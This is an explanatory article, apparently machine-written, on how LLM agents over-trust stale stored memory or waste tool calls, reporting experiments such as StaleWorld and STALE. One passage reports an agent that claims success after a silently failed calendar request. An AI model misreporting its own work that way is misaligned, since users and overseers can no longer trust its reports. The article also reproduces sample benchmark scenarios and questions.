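# Stored memory or a fresh look: how LLM agents over-trust stale memory and waste tool calls

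## Memory, tools and the choice between them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing during training. By itself, it can describe how to send an email but cannot send one. An LLM agent is an LLM joined to software that can act on its output. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

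Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. When a note is relevant to a task, the agent can act on it, check whether it is still true, or set it aside and work out the answer from scratch. Some agents act on outdated notes, and others spend time and money finding information they already have.

### Tool calls

A tool is an operation that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. A tool call is the model's request to run one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. The application, rather than the model, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then either requests another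 tool or finishes.

An agent can get fresh data, such as today's prices or the current contents of a database, only through tools. But each call adds at least one round trip between model and application, and the result takes up room in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall details less accurately as that window fills up.

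### Where an agent keeps what it knows

Some of an agent's knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which the agent cannot edit. The context window holds what happens during a session, but it starts empty in each new session. External memory is information that an agent stores outside the weights and can read in a later session. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant without external memory. Every Monday, the assistant rediscovers the layout of the same code, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

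In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) model an agent as drawing its next action *a* from a distribution π(*a* | *I*, *o*, *m*), where *I* is the standing instruction, *o* is what the agent currently observes and *m* is whatever it has retrieved from its store. The model reads the old note and the new observation as two pieces of text, and nothing in the formula gives the observation priority because it is newer.

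Copilot, the coding assistant from the code-hosting service GitHub, saves notes in one session for agents to use in later ones. In GitHub's (2026) example, Copilot reviews a code change and finds that a version number must match in three files. It calls a storage tool to save a short record of the subject, the fact, the reason the fact matters, and the file and line number of each occurrence. When an agent later starts a session on the same project, the software fetches the most recent records and places them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it begins work.

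Other systems leave more of the fetching to the model. Anthropic's *Memory tool* stores notes as files in a directory, and an automatic instruction tells the model to look there before doing anything else. The model lists the files, picks one that looks relevant and requests its contents, which come back as a tool result. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines the two methods. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file into every session, and the model opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. Reading a note can therefore take a tool call, but below, "check" refers only to a tool call made to find out whether a stored item still holds.

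Stores also differ in what they do with old entries. A retrieval memory keeps past records and returns those most similar to the current request. An update-on-write memory replaces the old value when a new one arrives. Both can return stale memory, meaning a stored item that was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. Selecting records by similarity does little to prevent this because, as Luo and colleagues point out, outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign and can remain just as close in meaning to the question. Overwriting helps if somebody supplies the new value, but it doesn't help with a silent change, which is a change in the world that no message, log or error reports to the agent.

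Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give an example that the rest of this section will use. A user asks an agent to pay a friend back for dinner through the payment service Venmo and gives the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number in the contacts app, finds the Venmo account linked to it, sends the money and saves the account in a note. When the user makes the same request some sessions later, the number belongs to a different contact, but nobody has told the agent. The note matches the request exactly, so the agent skips the lookup and pays the wrong person.

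### Exploration and exploitation

Choosing between a stored note and a fresh look seems similar to the multi-armed bandit, an old problem from probability theory. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. With each pull, the gambler receives a payout and learns a little about that machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that paid best in the past (exploitation) and trying others that might pay more in future (exploration). Acting on a note looks like exploitation, and setting it aside for a fresh look resembles exploration.

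The analogy is close enough for engineers to build on. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) presents MEMCON, a controller that uses a bandit algorithm to decide whether an agent should retrieve much or little from its memory, reuse an old plan, or search the memory again with different words. The controller learns from whether each task succeeded. With GPT-4.1-mini, it raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over an existing memory system, G-Memory, and cut the text the model had to read by 11 to 24 per cent. Such a controller learns which ways of using memory tend to work. Whether a stored phone number still belongs to a friend is a different question, and the analogy fits it less well in two ways.

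In the standard bandit problem, the gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it and accepting the result. An agent can look up the number before it sends any money or tries a new way of paying, so it can learn about the old option before deciding whether to use it. Some variants of the bandit problem allow something similar. *Online Learning with Costly Features in Non-stationary Environments* (2023) mentions bandits with paid observations, where the player can pay to see what any set of arms would have yielded. The problem the paper itself studies is perhaps closer, since its learner pays to observe features of the situation before choosing an arm.

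The other difficulty is that the world changes while the agent is away. *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) distinguishes machines whose state changes only when someone plays them ("rested") from machines whose state changes whether or not anyone does ("restless"). When a gambler returns to a restless machine, their prospects depend on how much time has passed. Phone numbers, prices and code are restless too. A note that worked ten times in a row may be worth little after six months, and the agent cannot tell how much from the ten successes alone.

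### What each option costs

An agent with a stored item has three options. It can reuse the item without checking it, for example by paying the account in its note. It can check the item first by looking up the account number and comparing the result with the note. Or it can re-solve the task, ignoring the note and working out the answer again from the live environment, with all the searching that the original task took.

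Suppose reusing a note uses 1 unit of some resource (money, time or calls), checking it uses 2 and re-solving the problem uses 10. Let *p* be the probability that the note is stale and *L* the loss, in the same unit, from acting on a stale note. Assume for now that checking and re-solving always give correct results.

- Reuse costs 1 + *pL*.
- Checking costs 2 for the check itself. With probability 1 − *p* the note passes and the agent reuses it for 1; with probability *p* it fails and the agent re-solves for 10. The total is 2 + (1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 3 + 9*p*.
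- Re-solving costs 10, whatever *p* is.

| Chance the note is stale | Reuse, *L* = 100 | Reuse, *L* = 10 | Check | Re-solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 51.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 96.0 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 10 |

When a wrong payment costs 100, reuse is cheapest only if *p* is below 2/91, about 0.022. Re-solving is cheapest only above 7/9, about 0.78, and checking is cheapest in between. The upper limit follows from a condition that Ren and Zhang derive. Checking is cheaper than re-solving when the check costs less than the saving from reuse multiplied by the chance that the note is valid, which here means 2 < 9(1 − *p*).

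With *L* = 10, however, checking is never the best choice. If the note is stale, reusing it costs 11 and re-solving costs 10, so a check that costs 2 can save at most 1. The agent does better to reuse the note until *p* reaches 0.9 and to re-solve after that. With the other costs unchanged, checking is the best choice for some values of *p* only when *L* exceeds about 11.6. The same note can therefore be worth checking before a payment but not before a casual mention in conversation.

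*p* rises as a note ages. Suppose a number has a one in a thousand chance of being reassigned each day. For a saved number, *p* then passes 0.022 after about 22 days and reaches 0.78 after about four years. An agent with *L* = 100 should reuse the note for the first three weeks and check it after that. Few agents have a daily rate like this to work with. Claude Code stamps many of its notes with the time of writing, so the model can work out a note's age but still has to guess how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date.

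The assumption that checks are perfect is optimistic. Suppose an agent has noted the most-played song in a music library, and its check covers only the three songs that led the list when it wrote the note. The check will miss a lower-ranked song that has since risen to first place. If a check misses one stale note in ten, the expected loss from checking at *L* = 100 rises from 3 + 9*p* to 3 + 18.1*p*, and re-solving becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 0.39 instead of 0.78. Re-solving can also fail. In Ren and Zhang's StaleWorld experiment, an agent with no memory failed about three in ten of the main tasks after the world had changed.

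Checking a note also takes more work when the note rests on more facts. Ren and Zhang simulated 5,000 combinations of question type, rate of change and cost. When an answer depended on a single fact or a few leading records, checking the stored answer had a little over half the cost of re-solving every time (6.0 against 11.5 for single facts). When an answer summed up many records, checking all of them had a cost of 11.5, the same as re-solving. One lookup is enough to check the phone number, but checking a stored total of last year's payments would mean looking up every payment.

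### Two ways to go wrong

An agent over-trusts stale memory when it reuses a note although a check or a fresh solution has a lower expected cost. It wastes effort when it checks or re-solves although reuse has a lower expected cost. The clearest waste is an unnecessary tool call, one whose result could not improve the answer or action given what the agent already has, such as looking up the number twice in one minute. A check at *p* = 0.01 is a milder case, because the number might have changed, but the check's cost exceeds its expected saving. The standard is the expected cost at the moment of choosing, so an agent that sensibly reuses a fresh note still chose correctly even if the number happened to change overnight.

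An agent may also reuse the note in one run and check it in the next. Even if both runs end well, this difference adds to the agent's run-to-run variance, which is how much its actions, resource use or results differ when it repeats the same task under the same conditions.

A developer who does not want to leave the choice to the model can add a governance mechanism, a rule or component around the model that decides what the agent stores, recalls, checks or blocks. In a simple example from GitHub's documentation, Copilot's memory deletes any stored fact that goes unused for 28 days. A verification gate is more active and can require a check before the agent executes a proposed action. If the check fails, the agent may abstain, meaning it declines the action. Telling the model to be careful is weaker than either mechanism. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that the model treats its memory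 files as context and may not follow them. It says anyone who needs to be certain of blocking an action should use a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

Copilot uses the weaker kind of check, in which the prompt asks the model to read the cited lines of code before relying on a memory. GitHub argues that the information is hard to find but easy to verify, and reports that a few read operations added no noticeable delay. When its engineers planted false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, the agents consistently caught and corrected them, but these memories were easy to catch because their citations failed as soon as an agent followed them. In a trial, developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83 per cent when it had none. The trial compared checked memory with no memory, so it doesn't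 show how much of the gain came from the checking.

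## One agent with unchecked, checked and no memory: the StaleWorld experiment

To measure what checking contributes, an experiment needs a group of agents that use their memories unchecked. GitHub's trial had no such group, but Ren and Zhang's experiment did. In their experiment, the same model attempts the same tasks with no memory, with unchecked notes in its prompt, and with notes that software first compares with the live apps.

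### Six attempts and one silent change

The StaleWorld benchmark has 787 tasks. It runs on AppWorld, which simulates Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, a phone, a notes app and a file system, and stores their data in working databases. The agent uses the apps by writing short programs that call them. In 431 tasks, it has to answer a question, such as which song in a library has the most plays or how many items are on a grocery list. Most of the others require an action, such as paying the owner of a phone number or accepting a roommate's payment request.

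The agent attempts each task six times, and each attempt is called an episode. The apps reset to a fixed copy of their data at the start of every episode, so a payment made in episode 2 is gone in episode 3, but the agent's notes carry over. After episode 3, Ren and Zhang edit the database so that the correct answer or recipient changes. The agent is not told about the edit, because every episode opens with only the request and the apps' documentation. Its memory doesn't contain the new fact either, unlike in the conversations that *STALE* (Chao, 2026) examines. In a second arm, called the stable arm, the agent attempts the same task six times on unedited data.

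AppWorld's grader would keep accepting the old answers after the edit, so Ren and Zhang recomputed the correct result for each edited database and confirmed that every task could still be solved. In each episode, an agent may call the model up to 15 times and interact with the apps up to 20 times, and it fails if it runs out. The main runs use Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

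### What a derivation certificate contains

The agent with unchecked notes has a retrieval memory. The software puts the latest note on the task into the prompt, and the model decides what to do with it. The agent has the same tools as the others, so it could look the answer up again.

The agent with checked notes uses what Ren and Zhang call derivation-certificate memory (DCM). A derivation certificate lists the facts that an answer depended on. Each fact is stored as a pair (*f*ⱼ, *v*ⱼ), where *f*ⱼ is a read-only query, or probe, that can fetch the fact again, and *v*ⱼ is the value it returned when the agent saved the note. The certificate is valid in the current world *W* only if *f*ⱼ(*W*) = *v*ⱼ for every pair.

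In the dinner payment example, after the agent pays the friend, the software saves the request, the friend's Venmo account and the certificate, which records that a lookup of this phone number returned this contact with this email address. When the request comes again, the software first tests whether the saved account follows from the saved facts. This test needs no tool calls and catches corrupted notes. When Ren and Zhang planted false notes in 16 runs, the test rejected all 16.

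Next the software repeats the lookup in the live contacts app. If every value matches, the note passes. For a question, the software submits the stored answer without calling the model. For an action, it gives the stored recipient to the model, which still has to make the payment because a valid certificate shows only that the recipient is right. If any value differs, the software withholds the note and the model solves the task again. If it succeeds, this produces a new note with a new certificate.

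Different tasks need different certificates. For an answer taken from a text document, the software stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. For the most-played song, it stores the identity of every song in the library and the play counts of the top three. Ren and Zhang wrote the rules for what to store by hand for each family of tasks in the basic version, DCM-Core. These rules cover 691 of the 700 tasks in two of the benchmark's three sets, which the paper calls the covered tasks. They cover none of the 87 tasks in the third, held-out set.

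### Success after the change

This is how the three agents did on the 700 covered tasks in episodes 4 to 6. Cost is the sum of one unit per app call, five per model call and one per thousand tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads or writes.

| Agent | Success, stable arm | Success, changed arm | Cost per success, stable arm | Cost per success, changed arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.724 | 0.689 | 206.7 | 219.3 |
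| Unchecked notes | 0.834 | 0.184 | 82.8 | 379.1 |
| Checked notes (DCM-Core) | 0.807 | 0.706 | 86.8 | 162.9 |

Unchecked notes gave the best results when nothing had changed and by far the worst when something had. To estimate how much of the drop in results the change caused, Ren and Zhang use difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They take the agent's gain or loss between the first and last three episodes in the changed arm and subtract its gain or loss over the same episodes in the stable arm.

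With unchecked notes, success in the changed arm fell by 0.600, from 0.784 to 0.184. In the stable arm it rose by 0.048, from 0.786 to 0.834, because the agent had more notes to draw on. The estimate is −0.600 − 0.048 = −0.648, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.685 to −0.611. Economists usually have to assume that their two groups would have followed the same path without the event. That assumption is easy to accept here because both arms have the same tasks, model and budget.

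The estimate for the agent without memory is −0.028, so the edits made the tasks slightly harder even for an agent with no stale notes to trust. The estimate for the agent with checked notes is −0.097, mostly because it had to solve the task again. In episode 4, right after the change, the agent with checked notes succeeded in 0.657 of tasks, fewer than the agent without memory (0.701). By episodes 5 and 6, the agent with checked notes had saved new ones and succeeded more often than the agent without memory (0.731 vs. 0.683). A longer period without further changes should widen that lead, and frequent changes could erase it.

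Averaged over the three episodes, checked notes scored only 1.7 points higher than no memory. Ren and Zhang repeated the experiment three times on a balanced sample of 100 tasks, two of those times with some randomness in the model's output. The average success rate after the change was 0.700 with checked notes, 0.684 with no memory and 0.300 with unchecked notes, with standard deviations of 0.015, 0.022 and 0.015. The advantage of checked notes over unchecked notes is much larger than this variation, but their advantage over no memory is about the same size as it. The clearer benefit of checked notes over no memory after a change is therefore their lower cost.

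These standard deviations describe averages over 300 episodes. A task can succeed in one run and fail in the next without changing the average, so they are a poor guide to how much results on a single task vary between runs. They are also no evidence that checking made the agent more consistent. In the stable arm, the standard deviation was 0.028 with checked notes and 0.010 with unchecked ones, though three runs are too few to conclude much from that difference.

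### How completely the model trusted its notes

In 1,260 episodes across the benchmark, the agent with unchecked notes faced a question it had answered correctly before the change. It submitted the old answer every time. The agent with checked notes submitted an old answer once. In that case the software had rejected the note, but the model ranked the songs wrongly and arrived at the old title by itself.

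The costs also give no sign that the agent with unchecked notes noticed a problem. Its cost per episode (cost per success multiplied by the success rate) was about 69 units in the stable arm and 70 in the changed arm, and it made about 5.4 model calls per episode in both.

The paper does not print the instructions that came with the notes, so their wording may have encouraged reuse. In a further test that avoids this problem, Ren and Zhang removed only the probes from DCM-Core, so the system relied on a note until an episode failed. Success in episode 4 dropped from 0.657 to 0.080.

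Unchecked notes also did badly in the changed arm when requests were reworded, as real users' requests probably would be. Ren and Zhang put notes from 56 tasks into one shared store, reworded the requests and let the software find notes by their text. It returned the right note more than 94 per cent of the time, but the right note could still be out of date. Success with unchecked notes was 0.917 in the stable arm and 0.256 in the changed arm, compared with 0.881 and 0.798 with checked notes.

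### What re-solving wastes

In the stable arm, the agent without memory used 206.7 units per success, compared with 86.8 for the agent with checked notes, and it also succeeded less often. At the token prices Ren and Zhang use, that is 3.3 cents per success compared with 1.2 cents. The gap measures the waste from always starting afresh, but not how often a model with a valid note would choose to ignore it, because the agent without memory had no notes.

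Checking added little overhead. In the stable arm, the agent used 86.8 units per success with checked notes and 82.8 with unchecked notes. In dollars, the checked notes were slightly cheaper, partly because the software submits a verified answer without calling the model, whereas the agent with unchecked notes has to call the model even to repeat the note. The comparison therefore combines the overhead of checking with a saving from automation that an unchecked memory could also have had.

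Ren and Zhang chose a weight of five units per model call, and they also tried weights from 0 to 100. In the changed arm, the agent with checked notes used the fewest units of the three at every weight they tried. In the stable arm, it used more units than the agent with unchecked notes at a weight of 5, but fewer at a weight of 20.

### Payments to the wrong person

The wrong payment to a friend's old phone number was one of the cases in the test. Outside the simulator, phone companies in the United States disconnect 35 million numbers a year and normally give them to new subscribers, according to researchers at Princeton University.

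StaleWorld has 283 tasks that consist only of actions, which makes 849 episodes after the change. With unchecked notes, the agent acted on the wrong target in 143 of them (16.8 per cent), for instance by paying the old recipient or texting a number that now belonged to someone else. It did so once with checked notes and once with no memory. Before the change, the agent made no such mistakes with any of the three setups.

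Yet the agent with unchecked notes had the highest success rate on these tasks after the change, at 0.433, compared with 0.406 with checked notes and 0.371 without memory. Ren and Zhang explain that its notes still helped with the parts of a task that the edit had not changed, so it finished within the budget more often. Its prompt was also slightly better suited to actions, since it already led in episode 1, when no agent had any notes. DCM-Core was at a further disadvantage because it discarded valid notes whenever an episode ran out of time.

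The agent that misdirected one action in six would therefore rank first by success. The other agents mostly failed less harmfully. Over all 700 covered tasks, 553 of the 617 failures with checked notes after the change came from running out of calls or interactions. An unfinished payment and money sent to a stranger each count as one failure in the success rate, but the payment can be tried again, while the money may not come back.

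### Checks that the model writes itself

Hand-written certificates are practical only for tasks that somebody anticipated. DCM-Core had no certificates for the 87 held-out tasks, so it re-solved every task and scored 0.552 after the change, the same as the agent without memory. The agent with unchecked notes scored 0.368.

In DCM-Auto, the model writes the certificate. Once it has finished a task, it may use up to two of its remaining model calls to write a small program that tests whether the answer still holds. The software runs the program on a fresh copy of the data and keeps it only if it

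- calls nothing but read operations and leaves the data unchanged,
- finishes within 15 seconds,
- makes at least two calls, which rules out a program that simply reports success, and
- costs clearly less than solving the task again.

If the program fails any of these tests, or the model has no calls left, the agent doesn't save a note and solves the task again next time.

DCM-Auto produced usable certificates for 54 of the 87 held-out tasks. Its success rate after the data changed was 0.559, hardly better than with no memory, but its cost per success was 255.2, compared with 331.7 for no memory. In the stable arm it scored 0.651, against 0.594 for no memory and 0.636 for unchecked notes. When the data changed, its certificates caught 34 of the 37 notes that had become invalid. The certificates for the other three left out a second condition on which the result depended.

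A third version, DCM-Repair, makes more use of each check. When a check fails, the software gives the model the old and new values of the fact that changed, so the model doesn't have to start from scratch. When a check on an action passes, the software reruns the program that worked last time, usually without calling the model. On the sample of 100 tasks, DCM-Repair scored 0.723 after the change, DCM-Core 0.717 and DCM-Auto 0.693. A reference agent that always had correct information about which notes were stale scored 0.707, below two of the three, so gaps of a point or two between versions probably mean little. The difference in the stable arm is more substantial, where DCM-Repair used 54.5 units per success and DCM-Core used 82.7.

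In all versions, the benchmark's grader decides whether an episode succeeded, and the system normally saves a note only after a success. Deployed agents seldom get such a reliable signal. But when Ren and Zhang let DCM-Core save notes from failed episodes too, it did no worse, scoring 0.721 on the covered tasks after the change.

### Expiry times instead of checks

A simpler governance mechanism is to give every note an expiry time and re-solve the task once the note expires. Ren and Zhang tested this on 49 tasks with ten episodes each. In each task, the data first stayed the same, then changed in ways that did not affect the answer, and finally changed in ways that did. The timing of these changes varied between tasks. A note expired two, three or four episodes after the agent last solved the task independently.

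| Policy | Success after real changes | Model calls per episode during harmless edits | Cost per success, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 2 episodes | 0.696 | 7.05 | 112.9 |
| Expiry after 3 episodes | 0.701 | 5.57 | 99.1 |
| Expiry after 4 episodes | 0.658 | 4.87 | 91.3 |
| DCM-Repair | 0.891 | 0.94 | 58.9 |

An agent with expiry times makes both mistakes from the previous section. It re-solves tasks whose answers have not changed, and it reuses a stale note if the change comes soon after a fresh solution. Shortening the expiry time reduces the second mistake but increases the first. Some of DCM-Repair's lower cost comes from rerunning old programs, which an agent with expiry times could also do, but that doesn't explain why DCM-Repair succeeded more often after the changes.

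Expiry times might do better if their designer knew how fast each kind of fact changes. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) tested this in a different simulated world, where paths close, settings change and prices move without notice. The agent starts with 26 notes and works for 2,000 steps. One policy rechecks notes on a schedule based on published estimates of how long such facts last. When the true rates of change were close to those estimates, its success rate was 68.3 per cent, as good as that of the paper's own scheduler, also called ERRAND. When facts changed at other rates, the policy's success rate fell to 46.7 per cent. The ERRAND scheduler updates its estimate of each note's validity from what the agent happens to observe, and checks a note only when the expected benefit is high enough. Its success rate stayed between 66.5 and 69.7 per cent over a tenfold range of rates of change.

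In the same study, an agent that rechecked eagerly and without a limit spent 70.7 per cent of its steps on checks, but still finished 4.5 points behind ERRAND, which had a cap on its checks.

### Checks that miss a change or cost too much

A certificate detects changes only in the facts it monitors. Ren and Zhang built 18 tasks like the earlier example of a song that rises from below the top three, and the usual certificates missed the change in every one. A fuller certificate that reads every item caught all 18, but used 27.6 read calls on average instead of 8.8. That was still less than re-solving, which took between 85 and 150 units.

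In the main experiment, the checks rejected all 537 notes that had become invalid by episode 4. This result was largely settled in advance, because Ren and Zhang wrote both the edits and the certificates. Before running any agent, they had confirmed that each of the 691 certificates passed on the old data and that none accepted the old result on the new data. The model-written certificates, which caught 34 of 37 cases, are perhaps a better guide to how the checks would handle changes that nobody had prepared for.

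A certificate can also monitor too much. If it covered the whole database, any edit would invalidate the note. In Ren and Zhang's simulation, a check of the full state rejected valid answers to ranking questions 41.3 per cent of the time. In StaleWorld, DCM-Core's narrower certificates rejected no valid notes in 3,271 checks after edits to unrelated songs, messages and payments.

The queries for which checking takes as much work as re-solving, those that combine many records, also come from that simulation. Checking took less work in every covered task in StaleWorld. Even for the sum of a month's Venmo payments, the software could check the stored total with three to five reads and no model calls, while re-solving took 8 to 11 model calls. Ren and Zhang excluded one task with many contacts because its check seemed to require too much work, but checking still took 143.8 units, compared with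 220.2 for re-solving. Checking loses its advantage when it has to read almost everything the original solution read and the solution needed little reasoning from the model.

### A world in which every answer changes

In the changed arm, the designers altered the result of every task after episode 3. The success rate of 0.184 therefore applies when every old result is out of date. In ordinary use, an agent would face a mix of changed and unchanged tasks.

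The two arms allow a rough estimate for such a mixture. If a share *s* of the tasks had changed, expected success in episodes 4 to 6 would be 0.834 − 0.650*s* with unchecked notes, 0.807 − 0.101*s* with checked notes and 0.724 − 0.035*s* with no memory. Unchecked notes would beat checked ones if fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks had changed, and would beat no memory if fewer than about 18 per cent had. These limits assume that a wrong payment is no worse than an unfinished one. An agent that handles money should start checking well before 5 per cent, and a later section covers gates for weighing the stakes of each action.

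### Other models

eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while a larger model in the same family has 2.4 trillion. The only other model Ren and Zhang tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Its success rate with unchecked notes was 0.497 in the stable arm and 0.090 in the changed arm. With checked notes, the rates were 0.493 and 0.380. It also acted on the wrong target 19 times after the change when it had no memory, so stale notes are not the only source of such errors in a weaker model.

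Some other models do the same. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tools that changed without notice. In one case, a calendar service renames its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that has used the old name keeps using it, the service accepts the request but stores an event without participants, and the agent reports success. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents with no experience of the tool succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, those with valid experience in all of them, and those with outdated experience in 23 per cent. Agents with experience almost never looked at the documentation before acting.

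One of the six, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back the stored result after every write and nearly always corrected its mistake. When Xu and colleagues told all six to do this, success with outdated experience rose from 46 to 91 per cent where the documentation was complete. However, the agents made more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience. Most of these tests kept the earlier task in the same conversation. When the agents relied on a memory file in a new session, outdated experience did about half as much damage.

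Models also differ in how often they retry commands that used to work but no longer do. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts these attempts. Qwen 3.6 27B, an earlier model of the same size as the one in StaleWorld, made the most, at 3.67 per task, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ren and Zhang's main model may therefore come from a line that is more prone to this failure than most.

Stronger models with a different kind of memory can avoid the collapse. *Recall or Recheck?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated phones whose contents keep changing after the agent's memory ends. The agents could search both the old records and the current phone. In some tasks, a later update had replaced what was in memory. Qwen3.8-Max solved 60.4 per cent of these tasks without memory and between 63.2 and 71.7 per cent with each of eight memory systems, so the outdated records did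 not lower its score. Gemini-3.7-Flash solved 34.9 per cent without memory and between 30.2 and 45.3 per cent with it. Both agents had to search for old records and work out an answer from them, whereas the agent in StaleWorld was given a finished answer in its prompt. The strength of the model and the form of the memory could each explain the difference, and no experiment has yet varied them separately.

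## When the new fact is in memory and the old one still wins: the STALE benchmark

After a silent change in StaleWorld, the agent could discover that its note was out of date only by checking the live apps. The STALE benchmark, by Chao and colleagues, covers a case that should be easier because the user has already told the assistant about the change. The assistant can get the right answer from its own records without calling a tool.

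### Conflicts that nobody states

A user tells an assistant that they love cycling ten miles to the office every day. Later, in a chat about something else, the user complains that the doctor wants their leg in a cast for another six weeks. They never say they have stopped cycling, but a person who remembered both remarks would work it out. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, in which a later remark makes an earlier memory false without contradicting it.

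STALE contains 400 such scenarios, split evenly between two types. In a same-attribute conflict, both remarks are about the same fact. For example, a user who was based in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new home in Austin. In a propagated conflict, the later remark is about something else, and the assistant has to infer its effect on the old belief. The cyclist's conflict is propagated, since the cast is about health and the old belief is about commuting.

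Each scenario comes with three questions, which the assistant answers separately:

- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds. Does the user still cycle to work?
- A loaded question takes the old belief for granted. Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could they try tomorrow?
- An open request mentions neither remark, but a good answer depends on the new state. The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and wants to know the best way to get there.

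LLMs wrote the scenarios, and researchers reviewed every one. The two remarks appear in separate chats within a history of 50 chats and about 150,000 tokens. The other chats come from an existing dataset, and Chao and colleagues filtered out any that might give a further clue. They also dated the questions to when the new fact still applied, so the cyclist's questions come before the cast is off.

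Another LLM, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marks the answers. It agreed with human markers on 95.8 per cent of a sample of 240. On open requests it was a little too strict, rejecting 7 of the 42 answers humans accepted, so the true scores there are probably somewhat higher.

However, every scenario in STALE contains a change, and the benchmark has no equivalent of StaleWorld's stable arm. An assistant could get full marks on the direct questions by always answering that the old belief may no longer hold. A high score is evidence that a system doesn't over-trust stale memory, but not that it still trusts valid memory.

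### Results by type of question

Chao and colleagues tested nine language models by putting the history in the prompt. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen3.5, and MiniMax-M2.5. They also tested five existing memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, adds a result for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models and systems, with same-attribute conflicts before the slash and propagated conflicts after it. CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' own memory system, explained below.

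| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
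| LightMem (GPT-4o-mini) | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM (GPT-4o-mini) | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, correctly answered 92 per cent of direct questions about same-attribute conflicts but only 30 per cent of loaded ones. In at least 62 per cent of those scenarios, it recognised the old belief as outdated when asked directly but accepted it when the question assumed it. No other plain model got more than 10 per cent of the loaded questions right. STALE words its loaded questions as if somebody other than the user were asking. This limits the ambiguity that would arise if a real user asked for a cycling route, since that user might have had the cast removed early.

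Most of the memory systems did not help. LightMem scored 17.8 per cent, about twice the score of GPT-4o-mini alone, and the other four scored between 5.1 and 8.3 per cent.

### Where LightMem loses the update

LightMem compresses conversations into short entries and consolidates them later. Chao and colleagues traced what happened to the old and new evidence at each stage.

While building its memory, LightMem retrieved the three stored entries most relevant to the new evidence. These included the outdated entry in 60.5 per cent of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3 per cent of those outdated entries for an update. It therefore found and flagged the old entry in about 2 per cent of all cases. In the rest, both the old and new entries stayed in the store.

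LightMem retrieved 20 entries for each question. For direct and loaded questions, these included the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time, but the outdated entry came first in 88.2 per cent of direct questions and 84.5 per cent of loaded ones. This is expected of a similarity search, because a question about cycling resembles a note about cycling more than a note about a cast. Even when the new evidence was among the 20 entries, LightMem failed 56.1 per cent of direct questions and 99.0 per cent of loaded ones.

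In the Seattle scenario, LightMem correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it retrieved the old entry first and the highest-ranked Austin entry tenth, and began its answer with advice about Seattle.

Ranking is only part of the problem. For open requests, the outdated entry ranked first in only 25.5 per cent of cases, yet LightMem failed 78.6 per cent of the cases where it had retrieved the new evidence.

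### Adding one obsolete fact

These figures show that LightMem often fails with both facts available, but they don't show that the old fact causes the failure. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with a task that needs no inference. The model receives numbered statements and an instruction to treat higher numbers as newer. One statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Kyd.

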